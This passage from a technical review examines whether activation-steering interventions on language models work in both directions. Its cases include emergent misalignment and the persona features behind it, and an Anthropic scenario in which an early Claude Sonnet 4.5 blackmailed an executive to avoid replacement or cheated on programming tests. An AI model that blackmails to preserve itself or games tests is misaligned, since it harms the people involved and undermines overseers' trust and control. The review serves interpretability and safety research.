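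The gains averaged 12.5 points on the questions used to choose the settings and 12.4 on new ones, so they are not a result of choosing the best settings. They also cannot come merely from the size of the push or from general disruption of the model. Shuffled labels were the hardest control to beat, particularly in Llama 3.1 8B, where the real vector beat them in 17 of 32 settings. This is probably because random shuffling rarely cancels out the real direction completely. Some of that direction, or its reverse, remains in the shuffled vector, and rescaling the vector to full length enlarges it.

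Raj cautions that these results do not make the vector a unique mechanistic representation of the behavior. The controls could not show that it is one, because they test whether the direction matters, and the directions in a parasite feature matter too. In the two-coordinate example, the diagonal would easily beat random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, since hardly any random direction would have a sizable component along b. To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers need other tests, such as ablation or a comparison with the whole activation.

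### Inputs that steering moves the wrong way

Steering can also backfire on some inputs even when the average gain is positive. Suppose a vector raises the probability of the targeted answer by 30 percentage points on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 14 points on the other 40%. The average gain is 12.4 points, the same as Raj's.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues documented such reversals in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). A vector's effect varied widely between inputs, and for some inputs it moved the model away from the intended behavior. The models they tested are now old, but Raj's results show that a reversal can affect a whole category of questions.

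Raj computed sycophancy vectors from questions about either politics or research on language processing, then tested each vector on the other subject. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 cases. When a vector clearly worked on its own subject, it typically kept a little under half of that effect on the other subject. In Mistral 7B, steering away from sycophancy with the research vector reduced sycophancy by 3.7 percentage points on research questions but increased it by 2.6 points on political ones.

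The effects of steering can be even less predictable in free-form text. Raj's steering worked in both directions on multiple-choice questions. In free-form text, however, steering toward hallucination and steering away from it both raised the average hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4.

Joschka Braun, in 2025 work with colleagues and a further account in 2026, links the reliability of steering to the example pairs used to compute the vector. Steering is more reliable when the activation differences within the pairs point in similar directions, and when the vector clearly separates examples with the behavior from those without it. If the differences point in many directions, their average may fit few of the pairs, and the behavior may not correspond to any single direction. Researchers can check both properties before steering, and afterward they can report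 both the average effect and the share of prompts on which the behavior shifted as intended.

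## Studies of personas, emotions and moral choice that tried both directions

Refusal suits a bidirectional test because the same chat model refuses some requests and grants others. Malicious advice is harder to test because a well-trained model almost never gives it, so researchers can try to induce it but have little to suppress. Some therefore fine-tune a second model that misbehaves, while others choose a behavior that one model shows some of the time. In either case, the strength of the evidence depends partly on whether the researchers used the same vector and model in both directions, whether they compared the vector with random ones, and whether the model still wrote coherent text.

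### Persona features in GPT-4o

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features behind this change. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, then took four steps:

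1. They ran GPT-4o and its misaligned versions on 44 prompts and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most after fine-tuning.
2. They added each of these features to the original GPT-4o at a fixed strength and looked for those that produced the most misaligned replies.
3. They adjusted the strength for each promising feature, allowing at most 10% incoherent replies, and kept the ten strongest.
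4. They subtracted these ten features from the misaligned models, with the same limit on incoherence.

Subtracting the features reduced misalignment. The researchers define a causally relevant feature as one that can both induce and suppress misalignment, but their description of the filtering mentions only induction. If they selected features by induction alone, the success of suppression is better evidence because it was not a condition of selection. The success of induction was better evidence in the preview of the refusal study for the same reason.

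The most effective feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks in which the user asks the model to adopt a persona. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm.

It is less clear that the two tests concern the same behavior. Adding the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while adding a satire feature did increase factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mix of misbehavior, and none matched the effect of a single feature. The overall misalignment score can therefore rise in one experiment and fall in the other even if the misaligned replies added in the first differ in kind from those removed in the second.

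### The same test in four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran a similar test on four open models. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and fine-tuned an aligned counterpart on good advice in the same domain. Comparing the two separates the effect of harmful training from that of, for example, medical vocabulary. They ranked SAE features by how much more active they were in the misaligned model, read short explanations of what each responds to, and chose 25 to 39 candidates per model.

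In each steering run, a model gave 30 replies to each of eight open-ended questions. GPT-4o-mini scored every reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. For each feature, the researchers report the highest misalignment rate they could induce while keeping incoherent replies to at most 10%.

| Model | Candidate features | Features that induced misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
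|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 36% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 27% |

The 62% rate comes from adding a Gemma 3 feature for jailbreaks that ask for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant. The model then called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, though it sometimes noted that they were hypothetical. The rate shows how far the feature can push an aligned model, but not that the fine-tuned model reached 35% through the same feature.

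In the three models other than Gemma 3, the researchers also steered with 50 random features per model, drawn from the same pool of features that had become more active. This is a stricter control than random directions. Steering with the random features produced average misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.2%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen candidates. Choosing features by their apparent meaning clearly helped find ones that induce misalignment, but a feature's rank by activation increase did not predict how well it did so.

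### Strong inducers that suppress weakly

Vetter and colleagues then subtracted the 25 successful features from the misaligned models. Some nearly eliminated misalignment and others hardly reduced it. The table gives misalignment rates for five features, under names that GPT-5-mini generated:

| | Added to aligned model | Subtracted, medical | Subtracted, legal | Subtracted, security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
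| **Gemma 2, misaligned and unsteered** | | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Megalomaniacal declarations | 35.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 11.7% | 14.6% | 9.6% |
| **Gemma 3, misaligned and unsteered** | | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |
| Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 5.4% | 16.3% | 6.3% |
| Lethal force advocacy | 12.5% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 21.3% |
| AI colonization briefing | 4.4% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 7.1% |

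The two Gemma 2 features induce misalignment about equally well, but only the first reliably suppresses it. In Gemma 3, the feature that was weakest at inducing misalignment was the best at suppressing it in two of the three domains, so a researcher who had tested only induction would probably have dismissed it.

The researchers conclude that induction strength does not predict suppression, but their tables suggest that the relationship varies by model. Averaging each feature's remaining misalignment over the three domains gives a rank correlation between induction strength and suppression strength of about −0.2 in Gemma 3, 0.3 in Qwen and 0.6 in Gemma 2. In Llama, the three features with usable results rank in the same order on both tests. The row for the fourth repeats the numbers of a Gemma 2 feature, apparently by mistake. These correlations are rough because each model has at most nine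 features, but they are as consistent with a weak or variable relationship as with none.

To explain the mismatch, the researchers suggest that suppression works best when a feature induces misalignment by the same mechanism that drives it in the fine-tuned model. A model can have several mechanisms that produce misaligned replies, and fine-tuning may use only some of them. Subtracting a feature that acts through an unused mechanism would then do little, even if adding it strongly increases misalignment.

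This is plausible, but the study does not test it, and one simple version fits the data badly. If misalignment were driven by the features whose activity increased most during fine-tuning, subtracting those features should reduce it most. In the medical version of Gemma 3, a feature for sarcastic asides had the 24th largest increase, and subtracting it lowered misalignment only from 35% to 22.5%. A feature for taboo content ranked 6,834th, yet subtracting it lowered misalignment to 7.5%. A more direct test would set a feature in the misaligned model to its value in the aligned model on the same prompt. If misalignment fell, the change in that feature would be part of the cause.

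Misalignment also fell when the researchers added features that fine-tuning had weakened. In the medical models, adding a feature for claims about the assistant's role lowered Llama's rate from 22.9% to 1.7%, and adding one for polite expressions of uncertainty lowered Gemma 2's from 27.5% to 1.3%. Because these interventions reduced misalignment without subtracting a persona feature, a large drop after subtracting one does not by itself show that the model had relied on it.

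The limit on incoherent replies was also looser for suppression. Many of the misaligned models exceeded the 10% limit before any steering, and for these the researchers accepted runs that stayed near the starting level. An incoherent reply cannot count as misaligned, so garbling the text lowers the misalignment rate. In the security version of Llama, subtracting the strongest feature lowered misalignment from 27.1% to 8.3% while incoherence rose from 17.9% to 22.9%. That 5-point rise could account for only part of the 19-point drop in misalignment.

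### One model with room to move both ways

When a study uses two models, differences between them could explain any mismatch. Studying a behavior that a single model shows about half the time avoids this problem. *From Behavior to Mechanism* studies such a behavior in Llama 3.3 70B. When asked for something that mildly conflicts with common values, such as a message with an unkind premise, the model sometimes "derails" by asking a clarifying question instead of answering.

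Ablating the study's direction for derailing more than halved the rate, as described earlier. The study also adds and subtracts this direction at layer 40, on 50 prompts that had no part in computing it:

| Strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +6 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that derail | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The abstract reports a rise "from 0% to 86%", which is the difference between the two steering extremes. The rise from the unsteered model is 46 points.

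This sweep used the same prompts at every strength, so it tests induction and suppression separately. Without steering, the model derailed on 20 prompts and answered the other 30. At −12, it stopped derailing on all 20. At +12, it derailed on 43. The reported p-value exactly matches a paired test in which 23 prompts changed from answering to derailing and none changed the other way, so steering induced derailing on 23 of the 30 prompts the model had originally answered.

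The replies stayed fluent at both extremes, which is surprising because a push of 12 is about as long as a typical residual stream activation at that layer. The study has a random control only for ablation, not for pushes of this size. Ablating a random direction in this model typically removes about 1% of an activation's length, so adding a random vector of length 12 would be a much larger disturbance.

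Subtracting the direction eliminated derailing, while ablating it only reduced derailing. Because subtraction can push the coordinate past zero and counteract other causes of derailing, this result does not mean that every derailed reply depends on the direction.

### Emotion vectors and preferences

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used steering to study emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They stress that the resulting vectors do not imply that the model feels anything.

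In one experiment on preferences, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess that rises when an item wins a comparison. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

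The researchers then steered the model while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by an average of 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with a rival would now win about 77% of their comparisons with "blissful" added and about 15% with "hostile" added.

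These figures come from adding two different vectors, so they are not the two halves of a bidirectional test. Adding "hostile" does not show whether subtracting "blissful" would lower the scores. Better evidence comes from all 35 vectors that the researchers tried at the same strength. The correlation between a vector's activation and the model's preferences predicted the effect of adding that vector (r = 0.85). A general disturbance from steering would not explain why some vectors raised the scores and others lowered them in this pattern.

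### Does raising "calm" suppress "desperate"?

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes two experiments on misbehavior. In the first, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model chose blackmail in 22% of cases, but the released version rarely does.

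In the first experiment, adding the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. In the second, the model faced programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Adding "desperate" increased cheating, and adding "calm" reduced it.

If the two vectors were exact opposites, adding one would be the same as subtracting the other, and the calm result would be a suppression test of "desperate". Otherwise the calm vector c has two parts. With d the desperate vector, scaled to length one:

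c = (c · d) d + remainder

As an invented example, suppose that c also has length one and that c · d is −0.6. Adding c then lowers the coordinate along d by 0.6, but it also adds a vector of length 0.8 at right angles to d. The reduction in blackmail may come from that second vector.

The "calm" and "desperate" vectors seem to oppose each other to some extent. Sofroniew and colleagues list the tokens whose logits each vector changes most. The "calm" vector's list includes "desperate" among the tokens it lowers, but the tokens lowered by the "desperate" vector include "pleased" and "enjoying" and not "calm".

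The steered replies also differ. When the researchers subtracted "calm" in the programming tasks, the model cheated with outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. To test suppression of "desperate", the researchers would therefore have to subtract or ablate "desperate" itself rather than add "calm". They could also add only the remainder from the equation above, to see whether "calm" works without lowering "desperate".

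The evidence for "calm" is more complete, because the researchers steered it both ways. In the programming tasks, adding it reduced cheating and subtracting it increased it. In the blackmail scenario, adding "calm" made blackmail less frequent, and subtracting it produced extreme replies, such as one declaring that the choice was blackmail or death.

The results for other emotions do not fit a single axis from calm to upset. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, even though nervousness is not a calm state. A moderate push toward "anger" also increased it, but under a strong push the model told the whole company about the affair, losing its leverage. The strong push would look like an improvement if only blackmail were counted.

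*Gemotions* repeats the blackmail experiment in an open Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters. The blackmail rate was 91% with "calm" subtracted, 89% with "desperate" added, 86% without steering and 82% with "calm" added. This order agrees with Anthropic's results, but with 100 trials per condition, chance could easily produce a 3-point difference from the baseline. Even the 9-point gap between subtracting and adding "calm" is of borderline statistical significance. The 86% baseline also leaves little room for steering to increase the rate.

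### Moral foundations

In psychology, moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, computed a vector for each foundation in 14 models, using differences in means over short moral scenarios. They added and subtracted each vector and measured the effect on answers to a standard questionnaire, reading the model's rating for each item from its logits.

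They varied ρ, the strength of the push as a fraction of the residual stream's typical length, from −0.2 to +0.2 in seven steps. At each layer they fitted a straight line to the change in the questionnaire score:

change in score = kρ + error

A combination of model and foundation passes if, in at least one layer, the slope k is positive, the line explains at least 90% of the variation, and the p-value is at most 0.05. Of the 70 combinations, 68 passed. The two failures were care and authority in the instruction-tuned Qwen3 30B.

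This filter requires an effect in both directions. If positive pushes raised the score linearly and negative pushes did nothing, a line through the seven points would explain only 75% of the variation, too little to pass. But the two effects can differ considerably in size. Without noise, a response that is linear on each side passes if the weaker side is at least 27% as steep as the stronger one.

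The filter's greater weaknesses are that it sets no minimum slope and needs only one suitable layer out of dozens. Almost any smooth response looks linear when the steering is weak enough, so a random vector might also pass at some layer. The main results don't include random steering vectors, which would show how often this happens.

The size of the slope is therefore more informative than the count of 68. For Mistral 7B, the reported slope is 0.13 in the base model and 2.62 in the instruction-tuned one. At the strongest push, these slopes correspond to changes of about 0.03 and 0.5 points on a five-point scale. Both changes count as control, but only the second is large enough to matter much in practice.

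Yu and colleagues also steered with combinations of ten SAE features per foundation. In 17 of 20 cases, the slope was steeper than with the original vector. They also measured accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test. With the original vectors, it fell by at most about 2 percentage points within the steering range they used. They did not test whether steered models still write coherent text, since the questionnaire doesn't require any.

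### When both signs move the behavior the same way

People tend to take more risks after a loss on paper than after a loss they have settled, which economists call the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for this effect in language models. In Gemma 3 4B, they subtracted average activations on prompts about open gains and losses from those on prompts about settled ones. The resulting direction at layer 18 distinguished the two kinds of prompt in 91% of new pairs, and in 81% of pairs that asked for a bet or an investment choice.

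They then steered along this direction and asked the model for a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. Positive strengths push toward "settled" and the negative one toward "open":

| Strength | Average change in wager, in francs | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.8 | 0 |
| +50 | +7.2 | 0 |
| +75 | +8.2 | 0 |
| +100 | +15.2 | 0 |
| +150 | +12.8 | 0 |

The positive and negative pushes both raised the average wager, and the negative push raised it more than the positive push of the same size. The median wager did not change, so the increase probably comes from disturbing the model or from a few unusual replies. Someone who saw only the four positive strengths might have concluded that a sense of settled accounts makes the model bet slightly more.

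The experiment gives weaker support to the claim that the direction has no influence on risk-taking, because the pushes may have been too small. Walsh and Barkett argue that even a small negative push should reverse the effect, but noise could hide a small effect at either sign. On the prompts about bets and investments, the two kinds differed by about 137 along the direction. If that figure uses the same units as the steering strengths, the only negative push was little more than a third of that difference.

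The format of the replies also adds noise. The researchers could not compare steered and unsteered answers for about a quarter of the 648 prompts, because the model had not given the numbers in a usable form. In a separate check, they asked the model to label each scenario as settled or open. It chose "settled" for 14.0% of prompts without steering, 19.8% at +100 and 12.0% at −100. Both small shifts have the expected sign, but they are only a hint that the direction affects how the model describes a situation, because the check used a slightly different version of the vector and some prompts contained the instructions twice.

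### The designs side by side

| Study | Same vector both ways? | Same model both ways? | Random control for steering or ablation? | Coherent text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o personas | Yes | No, original model up and fine-tuned models down | Not in the main results | At most 10% incoherent |
| Vetter and colleagues, open-model personas | Yes | No, aligned models up and misaligned ones down | Induction only, in three of four models | At most 10% incoherent for induction, often more for suppression |
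| Sofroniew and colleagues, preferences | No, different vectors | Yes | Comparison among 35 emotion vectors | Score uses logits, not text |
| Anthropic, blackmail and cheating | "Calm" yes, "desperate" described only upward | Yes | None described | No measure given |
| Yu and colleagues, moral foundations | Yes | Yes | Not in the main results | Score uses logits, not text |
| *From Behavior to Mechanism*, derailing | Yes | Yes | Ablation only | Fluent at both extremes |
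| Walsh and Barkett, wagers | Yes | Yes | No | About a quarter of comparisons unusable |

None of these studies reports a random control for both induction and suppression by steering. For emergent misalignment, suppression needs the control more, because the fine-tuned behavior seems easy to remove. Wang and colleagues almost completely realigned a misaligned GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to the insecure code that caused the misalignment, reduced misalignment to 0.5%. If such light, unrelated training can undo the behavior, steering with an arbitrary feature might undo some of it too.

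Some features failed to suppress misalignment in the open models, so a strong negative push does not always reduce it. In the medical version of Gemma 2, for example, misalignment was 27.5% before subtracting a feature for deceptive entrapment and 28.3% after. This is only a partial check, because the researchers had selected that feature for its ability to induce misalignment. Subtracting the same 50 random features that they used for induction would give a proper baseline.

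## Why the two directions give unequal results

An intervention can work in both directions but much better in one. Vetter and colleagues, for example, found persona features that strongly induced misalignment but barely suppressed it. A gap like this may reflect how the model computes the behavior. It may also come from the baseline, the scoring rule or the strength of the intervention.

### Removing an answer is easier than installing one

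Gemma 2 2B completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) tried to make the model output a different state's capital. They took features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that breaks down what the MLPs compute, and grouped them automatically by concept, such as "Texas" or "say Austin".

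Each intervention suppressed the original entity's features by adding −2 times their normal contribution, which more than cancels it, and induced the new entity's features by adding 20 times their normal contribution. The control did the same with random features from outside the relevant groups, using the same number in each layer.

| Task | Labeled features: old answer removed | Labeled features: new answer produced | Random features: old answer removed | Random features: new answer produced |
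|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 92.8% | 31.4% | 83.4% | 4.6% |
| Authors of books | 64.4% | 6.7% | 88.1% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 64.4% | 23.5% | 87.4% | 0.5% |
| Painters of paintings | 37.8% | 4.4% | 74.4% | 0.0% |

In three of the four tasks, random features removed the old answer more often than the labeled ones did, but they almost never produced the new answer. The labels would look worthless if the test measured only how often the old answer was removed.

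Birardi and Paulo then searched for the best strength and the best combination of feature groups for each pair of entities. This raised the labeled features' success at producing the new answer to 72.8%, 77.8%, 41.7% and 18.9%. Taking the best of three random sets, also with a search over strengths, gave 0.7%, 0%, 7.6% and 1.1%. (The 0.7% for US states is puzzling, because the best of three random sets should not do worse than the 4.6% of a typical one. Both figures are far below 72.8%.)

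The paper explains the asymmetry by saying that any broad disruption can remove an answer, while installing one requires features that encode it. Part of the gap also comes from the scoring, since thousands of continuations count as "not Austin" and only one counts as "Sacramento". Every run also amplified features by a factor of 20, and amplifying even random features may have been enough to displace the old answer. The experiment therefore cannot show that the negative half removed it, but running each half separately would settle the question.

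### Steering toward English and away from it

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, changed the language seven models replied in. At each layer, Srivastav found a direction that separates sentences in two languages, then steered along it at many strengths. The table gives the share of replies, across all layers and strengths tested, that were in the target language and not highly repetitive.

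| Model | Other language | Away from English | Toward English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | Chinese | 28.8% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Chinese | 14.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Chinese | 6.6% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chinese | 13.7% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Chinese | 20.9% | 34.5% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | Chinese | 11.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | Spanish | 23.2% | 44.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Spanish | 20.2% | 35.9% |

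Steering toward English worked over a wider range of settings in all eight cases, but the best setting was often equally good in both directions. All four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters reached complete control in each direction at some layer and strength. Reporting only the best setting would have hidden the asymmetry.

General disruption does not explain the steering effect itself. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5 2B, steering toward Chinese produced 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for a random push of the same length. Steering toward English left 0.1% Chinese characters, compared with 86.6% for the random push.

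The scoring may favor English in the Chinese experiments because it relies on the share of Chinese characters. Nonsense in Latin letters would apparently count as English unless it was repetitive. But English also had the advantage in the Spanish experiments, which used a classifier to identify the language.

A more likely cause is that these models fall back on English. When Srivastav ablated the language direction at the last layer of Qwen 3.5 2B, the share of Chinese characters fell from 89% to 18%. In the Chinese–Spanish experiments, neither direction had a consistent advantage.

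### Good news at the opposite sign

In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) computed a "good news" direction in three small models by subtracting activations on neutral prompts ("I just received an email about my PhD program today") from activations on happy ones ("I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today"). Venkatesh then added and subtracted this direction at equal strength on 50 unemotional prompts and checked whether the model's next-word probabilities became more positive or more negative.

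| Model | Shifted positive when added | Shifted negative when subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 92% | 84% |

The negative end of the scale is mostly neutral. The score compares words such as "congratulations" and "thrilled" with "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry". Only "sorry" suits bad news, so a negative shift mostly means that the model became less enthusiastic. The percentages also count every shift, however small, and the experiment has no random control. A direction with no consistent effect might shift around half of the prompts each way, so 70% is weaker evidence than it seems.

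### Training one vector for both signs

Researchers usually compute a steering vector without checking how well it suppresses anything, which might explain some of these gaps. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained vectors for both purposes. Their method, called RePS, uses pairs of replies to the same instruction, one that includes a concept (such as the Golden Gate Bridge) and one that does not. It trains a vector w toward two goals:

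- With a positive multiple of w added, the reply with the concept should become more likely than the plain one.
- With the activation's positive part along w removed, the plain reply should become more likely than the one with the concept.

The second operation is

h' = h − (max(0, h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. It resembles directional ablation but leaves negative coordinates alone.

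The table compares these vectors with ones trained only to produce text containing the concept. A language model rated the replies on the presence or absence of the concept, instruction following and fluency, and the three ratings combine into a score from 0 to 2.

| Model and layer | Steering, ordinary training | Steering, RePS | Suppression, ordinary training | Suppression, RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
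| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 1.211 | 1.205 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.936 | 0.929 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 1.154 | 1.100 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 0.862 | 0.834 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 1.219 | 1.230 | 0.912 | 1.035 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | 1.228 | 1.269 | 0.940 | 1.031 |

In the two Gemma 2 models, training for both purposes improved steering and slightly worsened suppression. In the two larger Gemma 3 models, it mainly improved suppression. Training for only one purpose may therefore explain some of the weak suppression in the larger models, but not in the smaller ones. The steering and suppression columns are not comparable because they use different prompts and opposite criteria.

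The suppression test also used a different operation from the one used in training. The researchers subtracted a multiple of w, whereas training had removed only the part along w. A vector trained for one operation may not be the best one for the other.

### Floor and ceiling effects

A rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move in one direction, so equally strong interventions in opposite directions produce unequal percentage-point changes unless the baseline is near 50%.

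The log-odds scale that Arditi and colleagues used to choose their refusal vector removes this limit, since log(p / (1 − p)) is 0 at 50% and has no upper or lower bound. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that steering shifts the log-odds of a behavior by a constant amount for each unit of strength. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward five personas, such as a narcissist, and also put up to 128 example answers in the persona's voice into the prompt. Their model of the results is

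log-odds of the persona's answer = am + b + γNᵏ

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and k is below 1, so each further example adds less. The constants a, b, γ and k come from fitting the data. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. It fails at large strengths, and in some other models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

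Suppose the baseline is 22%, which was the blackmail rate of the early Claude Sonnet 4.5. The odds are 0.22/0.78 ≈ 0.28, and the log-odds are about −1.27. A push of +2 brings them to 0.73, or 68%. A push of −2 brings them to −3.27, or 4%. The behavior rises by 46 percentage points in one direction and falls by 18 in the other, though the pushes are equal. Other baselines give other apparent asymmetries:

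| Baseline | After a shift of −2 | After a shift of +2 | Fall, in points | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3% | 13% | 2 | 11 |
| 22% | 4% | 68% | 18 | 46 |
| 50% | 12% | 88% | 38 | 38 |
| 78% | 32% | 96% | 46 | 18 |

If a floor or ceiling is the only cause, the two changes should be equal when measured in log-odds. The direction that looks easier should also switch between prompts with a low baseline and prompts with a high one.

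The derailing results for Llama 3.3 70B fail the first of these checks. From a baseline of 40%, a push of −6 lowered the rate to 4% and a push of +6 raised it to 60%. In log-odds, the fall is 2.8 and the rise is only 0.8. The 4% is only two replies out of 50, but even five replies would have given a fall of 1.8, so suppression was easier in that experiment.

Such gaps seem to be common when researchers influence models through the prompt. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) adds cues favoring one option or the other to moral dilemmas and measures the change in log-odds. Even when the model had no initial preference, the two cues had significantly different effects in roughly 40% of cases. When it did have a preference, it was usually easier to strengthen that preference than to weaken it, which is the opposite of what a ceiling effect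 would produce.

A ceiling can also make a comparison meaningless. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) studies how models change their answers under peer pressure, and tests whether steering can prevent harmful changes while sparing helpful ones. In one condition with a 32-billion-parameter model, steering brought accuracy to nearly 100% in both kinds of case. The researchers do not interpret the difference between the two accuracies in that condition, because both had little room to rise.

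### General damage

General damage to the model usually makes suppression look easier, as it did with the random features in the attribution-graph study. A model that produces nonsense will stop refusing, flattering or speaking Chinese, but it will seldom start doing any of these by accident. For behaviors that count as failures, such as giving wrong answers, damage makes induction look easier instead.

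Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, offer some theory of how the damage grows. In a simplified language model, they prove that steering by a small α raises the average prediction error on ordinary text by approximately

cα²

where c is never negative. The formula has no term in α itself, so small pushes of either sign do equal damage. They found the same U-shaped curve around zero in real language models.

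This suggests a rough way to separate the two effects. Damage tends to move the behavior the same way under both signs, while a real effect of the direction reverses with the sign:

- Signed effect = (change at +α − change at −α) / 2
- Common effect = (change at +α + change at −α) / 2

In the story experiment with OLMo, the share of social events rose by 17 points under positive steering and fell by 24 under negative steering. The signed effect is 20.5 points and the common effect is −3.5, which fits the finding that a random push also lowered the share. In the wager experiment with Gemma 3 4B, the change was +7.2 francs at +50 and +11.8 francs at −50. The signed effect is −2.3 francs, which has the wrong sign, and the common effect is +9.5. For rates, the calculation should use log-odds, because a floor also creates a common effect when changes are measured in percentage points.

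A researcher can identify general damage by checking whether a matched random control reproduces the change in one direction but not the other. This requires running the control in both directions.

For strong steering, a random push of the same length is not an adequate control. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares strong, simultaneous pushes along several SAE features with random pushes of the same size. In a Gemma model, amplifying the features made 58.3% of outputs degenerate, compared with 1.7% for the random pushes. Raj matched controls by how much they disrupted unrelated prompts, which is fairer here, and the matching succeeded in 94.7% of attempts.

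Lowering the steering strength is another useful check. Birardi and Paulo retried 42 swaps involving Tulsa, Oklahoma, that had failed at a strength of 20, and 37 of them succeeded at a strength of 5. In a small sample of 30 US swaps, none succeeded once steering had changed the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of more than 12. Steering too strongly can thus make an induction test fail while improving the score on a suppression test. If induction improves at lower strength and suppression gets worse, damage from steering probably caused much of the original gap.

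### Redundancy

The OR and AND gates that Heimersheim and Nanda describe also produce unequal results. Induction looks easier when any one of several components can sustain a behavior (OR), as in self-repair. Suppression looks easier when the behavior needs several components together (AND).

The way a researcher searches for components can create the same imbalance. Chen and colleagues describe a denoising search that restores one component at a time and leaves it restored if nothing happens. In an AND gate with two inputs, restoring the first has no effect, so the researcher judges it irrelevant. Restoring the second then brings the behavior back, because the first is still restored, and the researcher keeps only the second. Noising the second input removes the behavior, but denoising it alone in a fresh run does nothing, because the first input is corrupted again.

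A researcher can test for redundancy by intervening on the whole group of components in both directions. If the gap between the two results closes, the components were substituting for each other or relying on each other. Both interventions must act on the same parts of the model, because adding a vector at one layer and ablating it at every layer can produce a gap even without redundancy.

Redundancy may explain Srivastav's ablation results. In Qwen 3.5 2B, removing the language direction at a single early or middle layer did not stop the model from writing Chinese, though steering toward English worked across many layers. Later layers may have recovered the language from other information in the residual stream.

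The two interventions also differed in size. Srivastav's ablation sets the coordinate to its average over both languages, about halfway from Chinese to English, while steering at a strength of 1 moves it the full distance. Two separate tests, ablating every layer at once and steering by half the distance, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Saturation

Under a ceiling, a stronger push still changes the log-odds, though the percentage barely moves. Under saturation, the log-odds stop changing as well.

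Taimeskhanov and colleagues show why this must eventually happen in a transformer. Because the model normalizes the residual stream before computing its logits, the added vector dwarfs everything else as α grows, and the logits approach

LN(v)Wᵀ for large positive α, and LN(−v)Wᵀ for large negative α

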